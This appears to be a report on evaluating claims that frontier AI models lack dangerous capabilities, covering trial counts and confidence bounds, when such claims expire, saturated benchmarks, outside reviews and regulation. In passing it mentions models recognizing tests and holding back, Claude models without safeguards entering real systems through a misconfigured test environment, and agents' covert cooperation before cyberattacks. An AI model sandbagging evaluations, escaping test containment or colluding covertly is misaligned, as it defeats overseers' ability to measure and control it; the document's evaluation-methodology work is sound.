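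Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests unless the assumptions behind those conclusions are justified. They suggest that regulation could stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. This rule would be very strict, because they also think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, especially for models that act on their own. A developer could easily disclose its assumptions without accepting the rule about stopping development. Disclosure lets readers see which assumption to challenge, and the easiest response to a challenge is often to make a narrower claim.

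### What each sample size supports

Kaur's "claims ladder" lists how many trials without a success each kind of claim requires, depending on which success rate would be unacceptable.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success rate is below a calculated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
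| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare the unacceptable rate with a rate half as high. Comparing it with a rate of zero, for a model that never succeeds, would take only about half as many trials. Kaur's practical maximum of 100,000 trials is enough for every claim in the first three columns, but only for the upper bound in the last column.

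The 300 failures in the 12-channel example support the first three claims at a rate of 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, they support only an upper bound, which is ten times too high to be useful. The 25 failures in a single channel support only an upper bound at any of these rates.

Readers can check a claim against the table only if the developer reports enough detail. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur's proposed template has 22 fields, mostly for information that the evaluator already has. The table below shows the main fields with invented entries for the 12-channel example, assuming the capability is exploiting a memory flaw in a small program.

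| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A user with no security training |
| Procedure | Fixed prompts; helpful-only model with a command line; at most 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Unit of trial | One conversation, with no memory of earlier ones |
| Trials and successes | 300 and 0 in total; 25 and 0 in each channel |
| Attempts per task | One |
| 95% upper bound | 1.0% for the equally weighted average; 11.3% for each channel |
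| Success rate with the capability | At least 15% in every channel, from a positive control |
| Success rate without the capability | At most 1.0% in every channel, from 300 failures per channel by a small, old model |
| Standard of evidence | The odds of a 1% success rate, as opposed to 0.5%, must fall by a factor of 100; they fell by a factor of 4.5 |

The last row matters most for a release decision, because the test didn't meet the standard even though the model never succeeded.

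Kaur's other fields include the smallest difference the test could detect, how closely the inputs resemble real use, and how consistent the results are across rewordings. In the final field, the evaluator states whether the true rate might be too low for any feasible test to detect and, if so, names the other evidence for the claim.

### Wording the result

A press release about the 12-channel test might read:

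> Extensive testing in eight languages, three formats and two media confirms that the model cannot exploit memory flaws.

"Cannot" covers every input, which no finite test of this kind can support. The list of languages, formats and media also suggests that the evaluator tried them together, when the design changed only one setting at a time. The evidence supports something like this:

> In November 2026, version 2.1 of the model, trained without refusals, failed in all 300 attempts to exploit a memory flaw. It made 25 attempts in each of 12 listed channels, on different tasks drawn at random from a pool of 5,000. For each attempt, it had a command line and up to 2 million tokens. With 95 percent confidence, its success rate is at most 1.0 percent on average across the channels, weighted equally, and at most 11.3 percent in each channel. A model known to have the skill succeeded in at least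 15 percent of attempts in every channel. These bounds assume that the model was trying to succeed.

The statement is longer, but every number in it tells the reader something that the press release hid. It leaves out

- the 84 untested combinations of settings, such as Russian program code;
- languages, formats and media that weren't on the list, such as Korean or speech;
- persistent users, who can make many attempts in the same channel;
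- users who build on partly successful attempts, or who have better tools or larger budgets;
- anyone who trains the model further;
- a model that recognized the test and held back.

The evaluator should publish this list with the statement. An official who wants to know whether amateurs could misuse the model needs evidence on at least the third and fourth items, such as whole campaigns by skilled testers.

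### When the claim expires

The record of 300 failures will always be true, but it becomes a worse guide to what people can do with the model.

A change to the model is the clearest reason to test again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, so engineers can't assume that the program is at least as reliable as before. Further training could likewise add a skill or remove whatever was suppressing it. Repeating a small part of the test after each update would reliably catch only large changes. Twenty-five new trials in one channel would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a success rate of 11.3 percent, but only a 22 percent chance of detecting a rate of 1 percent.

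The claim should also lapse if the developer gives the model new tools or a larger token budget, or if the weights become public. It should lapse if better elicitation techniques appear, even if the developer has changed nothing. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public rankings of AI agents for new techniques. They also recommend cautious thresholds, because some people will keep their improvements secret.

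One verified success by a user should trigger a new test, even if the claim is only about an average. If the success came through an unlisted channel, the evaluator should add that channel and look for others that are missing. Evidence that the model recognized the test and held back is more serious, because it casts doubt on the results from all 12 channels. A grading fault that could have turned successes into failures also casts doubt on all of them.

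A fixed end date for the claim is also useful, since nobody will notice every relevant event. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of testing will also lack the dangerous capability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that developers are trying to improve some of the underlying skills, because those skills make products more useful. They want developers to state in each safety case what observed behavior would invalidate it.

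Expiry has practical consequences only if someone can act on it. Goemans and colleagues call for a written procedure for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. Before a release of the weights, which is irreversible, the evaluator has to allow for several years of better tools and techniques. For a model that stays under the developer's control, the statement about the 12-channel test could end:

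> This statement expires on May 31, 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its token limit changes, if anyone obtains the weights, or if anyone demonstrates the capability.

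## How developers, institutes and regulators test for absence

Developers and outside evaluators usually judge whether a model has a dangerous capability by weighing test scores, trials with experts and comparisons with earlier models. Their published conclusions rarely look like the statement about the 12-channel test. Kaur found that developers seldom report the exact counts readers would need to calculate an upper bound themselves.

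Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each of its Claude models. Sonnet models are less capable than Opus and Mythos models, and Fable models are Mythos models with stronger safeguards. The table below draws on Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026), and for Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026). It also includes METR's conclusions about Mythos 5 (METR, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). The last row gives OpenAI's position on its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*.

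Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

| Evaluator and model | Capability | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Automating AI research | Lower scores than Mythos 5 on every automated test | "does not cross" the threshold |
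| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Developing novel weapons (CB-2) | Automated tests and trials with people | "falls short" of the threshold, with "some uncertainty" |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Developing novel weapons (CB-2) | Results close to those of Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | treated as lacking it |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Developing new offensive cyber capabilities | Internal tests | "no indication" that it can |
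| METR, Mythos 5 | Automating research projects that last several weeks | 38 software tasks, a research task and other information | "likely unable" |
| METR, Mythos 5.2 | Fully automating AI research | Tests, a questionnaire and an interview | "uncertain", but "unlikely" |
| OpenAI, Astra | Critical cyber capability | Assessment against OpenAI's own threshold | not ruled out |

The firmest wording, used for Sonnet 5, rests on a comparison with Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 falls short of a threshold and Sonnet 5 is weaker, Sonnet 5 probably falls short too. But any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5, and a model that does worse on every test could still do better in an untested channel. "No indication" is weaker than it sounds, because it would also be true if the tests couldn't detect the capability.

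Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports multilingual tests only in its chapter on general capabilities, including Global-MMLU and MILU, a test in Indian languages. Good scores suggest that a model works well in those languages, but these tests don't include dangerous tasks. The card is clearer about refusals. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards that protect Fable 5.1, used a helpful-only version for some tests, and gave outside evaluators versions with and without refusal training.

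METR's summary for Mythos 5 is only a few paragraphs long. It gives the number of software tasks and compares the results with those of an earlier model. It does not state the languages, rewordings, encodings, media, attempts per task or token limits, or whether METR used a helpful-only model, fine-tuning or a positive control. METR may have done some of these things, but a reader can't tell which channels the conclusion covers.

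### Ruling out a capability because of a model's weaknesses

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 5.5 and novel weapons on the model's weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests, and it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

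Reports on models released before and after Opus 5.5 describe similar weaknesses. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists poor strategic judgment, trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and a preference for complicated plans over practical ones. At least a dozen experts tested that model and gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. In a trial on writing virology protocols, the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and none was complete.

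Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a later trial with Mythos 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation was.

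A consistent weakness is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a run of failures alone, because it helps explain the failures. If a model keeps mistaking minor variations for new ideas, its next 100 plans will probably have the same flaw. An evaluator can also check whether the flaw appears in harmless research, where examples are much easier to collect.

However, a skilled user may make up for a model's poor judgment. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes the CB-2 threat as a well-resourced team using a model in place of extremely specialized expertise. Such a team may include good scientists. If one in 50 of the model's ideas is sound and someone on the team can recognize it, the other 49 matter much less. The argument from weaknesses is therefore stronger for a team with nobody who can judge the model's ideas.

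Some of the failures may also have come from the test itself. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 trial reported significant problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. Better software could remove these problems.

The trial was also small, with sixteen people answering the survey question in each scenario. Even if each had worked alone and none had produced an adequate plan, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be 17 percent. They worked in teams, so there were fewer independent attempts and the bound would be higher.

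Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision. The feasibility scores suggest that the model is still far from the threshold, while the estimate of working days saved rose by almost 80 percent between two models released within two months of each other. A developer that hasn't chosen a pass mark in advance can give more weight to whichever measure supports the conclusion it prefers.

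Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss gains that build up over several releases. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test with a threshold of 60, and each new release scores 3 points higher. The seventh release crosses the threshold, even though no release differs much from the one before. Evaluators can catch this by comparing each model with the threshold itself or with a fixed older model. Anthropic had already called its CB-2 judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models.

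MCNAIR also notes that the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. To its knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Expert trials can reveal poor judgment that an automatic score would miss, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat in many languages and formats.

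### Assuming a capability is present until evaluators exclude it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

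In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because the company couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capability. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, then extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

By the time OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems and with little human direction. OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release. If it had treated the uncertainty in August as evidence that the capability was absent, it would have been wrong. This one case doesn't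 show how often such caution is justified.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in 2025. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company assessed the risk from biological weapons with expert testing, trials of how much the model helped people, and virology tasks. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

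If a policy assumes that a capability is present until testing rules it out, an inconclusive test has the same consequence as a positive one. This gives the developer a reason to test well, because only a sensitive test can support a release with fewer restrictions. Assuming that the capability is absent until a test finds it rewards weak testing, since a developer that tests badly is less likely to find it.

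Kaur's way of weighing the two errors also shows when the policy makes sense. If releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards is 100 times as bad as adding them to a safe model, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1 percent.

The policy needs a standard for ruling out a capability. If the standard required complete certainty, the developer would have to treat every model as dangerous, but a lenient standard would leave the policy with almost no effect. The developer should therefore set the success rate, the users and the level of confidence before it tests the model.

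Developers don't have to rule out a capability that their policy sets no threshold for, even if they test for it. Anthropic tests for cyber capabilities, but its August 2026 risk report leaves cyber risks out of its main threat models, which cover autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this omission odd.

Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good reasons to doubt that the model could manipulate real people, but they don't show that it couldn't. Under a strict presumption of capability, Anthropic would treat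 the model as having reached the threshold until a better test excluded it.

A finding of absence can also become outdated when the same model is used in a new product. Later in September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. Such an agent has more time and more chances to act than a model that answers one request, so an earlier finding might not cover it.

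### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show how capable they are. It can still show that a model has a capability, but not where the model's abilities end, because an evaluator needs tasks the model fails to find that limit.

In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound with these tasks. It therefore drew on other evidence to judge that the model was "likely unable" to automate long research projects. For example, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritized poorly in an open-ended research task. METR also considered background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It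 warned that a more confident assessment would need more time and tests.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with a model it calls Model 2. According to Axios, the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. A claim that such a model lacks a capability still matters, because the developer's own staff and systems are exposed to whatever the model can do.

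*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's efforts to keep up with improving models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer or person can check. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

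At that rate, models would complete half of all 100-hour tasks after about seven more months. Making such tasks is slow because someone has to find out how long they take people. Timing three skilled people on each of 50 such tasks would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. METR could use fewer tasks or estimate the times, but it would then be less certain how difficult the test was.

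Harder tasks are also harder to grade. A program either works or doesn't, but judging a month-long research project may require experts to read it closely, and they may disagree. Evaluators are likely to rely more on such judgments as models saturate the tests that are easy to check, so it becomes more important to define in advance what would count as a failure.

### What outside evaluators can check

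An outside evaluator can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, but only with enough time and access. METR's work on Anthropic's models shows how much both can vary. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, with a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks.

METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. The table shows what was available to METR for each review.

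| Subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Tests, background trends and a little information from Anthropic | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests over 10 business days | Could review and edit |
| Opus 5.5 | Included five tasks over 10 business days | Could review and edit |
| Mythos 5.2 | Tests and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit |
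| Misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Automated research section | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic wrote in its system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that external testing was consistent with its own conclusions about automated research. This is weak support. METR's main evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, so the two assessments weren't independent. For Opus 5.5, METR stated that it hadn't set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

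In the misalignment section of its risk report, Anthropic addresses the danger that a model might cause serious harm by pursuing its own aims. It first argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection. It then argues separately that serious misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. These arguments could in principle hold even if the first failed. Anthropic also acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

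Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and training the models to behave well. The capability claim was therefore more important than the structure of Anthropic's argument suggests. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

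METR used much more internal information in its review of the automated research section. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is supposed to give people time to act before the danger arrives. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date Anthropic's assessment covered.

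Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 5.5 partly on internal measures that didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The upper end of that range matters more for a claim of absence, and it is well above a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for automated research.

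UK AISI tests models with their safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the danger of this kind of testing. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because another company had misconfigured a test environment. In its own test of Mythos 5, UK AISI deliberately gave the model internet access.

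Evaluators have to balance realism against containment. An agent with no internet access might fail a task that it could do with access, so its failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. But giving it access might let it harm people outside the test. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by copying the relevant websites and services into an isolated network, though this may also make it easier for the model to recognize that it is being tested.

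### Joint tests in several languages

Government institutes in the international network now known as NAAIMES jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, and the other participants came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

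The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the model judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and human judges need clearer instructions.

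The exercise measured whether models gave harmful answers, and a model that refuses in all ten languages may still have the capability. But evaluators could divide the work the same way to test capabilities. Each institute could give a helpful-only model the same tasks in its own language, have local specialists check the translations and grade the answers, and run a positive control in that language.

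An exercise like this would be harder for dangerous capabilities. The institutes would have to share sensitive tasks, and developers would have to trust all of them with a model that doesn't refuse. A single institute could instead hold the model and run tasks that the others had translated. Harmless tasks that require similar skills could also show which languages to test more closely, without anyone having to share the dangerous tasks.

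### What laws and standards require

The European Union's Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements on elicitation. Developers who sign it must match the abilities of potential misusers, reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests brought out less than the model's full ability. The Code doesn't specify a confidence level or which languages and formats to test, so two developers could both comply but make claims of very different strength.

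California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law leaves developers to decide how to elicit capabilities, which inputs to test and how to calculate uncertainty. Anthropic describes how it complies with this law and the EU Code in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

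NIST's guidance is voluntary and focuses more on statistics. Keller and colleagues distinguish between a benchmark's fixed questions and the wider population they represent, which is especially useful for claims that a model lacks a capability. An evaluator who follows this distinction has to state whether a low score describes 200 particular tasks or all tasks of that kind. Evaluators still have to choose the population and the threshold themselves.

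In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. But the government could publish the required sample sizes, controls and confidence levels without revealing any questions. Without those details, outsiders can't judge what a pass shows about a model.

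Of these rules, the California law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk most directly affects how developers word their conclusions. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might have to defend in court a claim that a model "cannot" do something if its evidence shows only that the model failed a limited set of tests.
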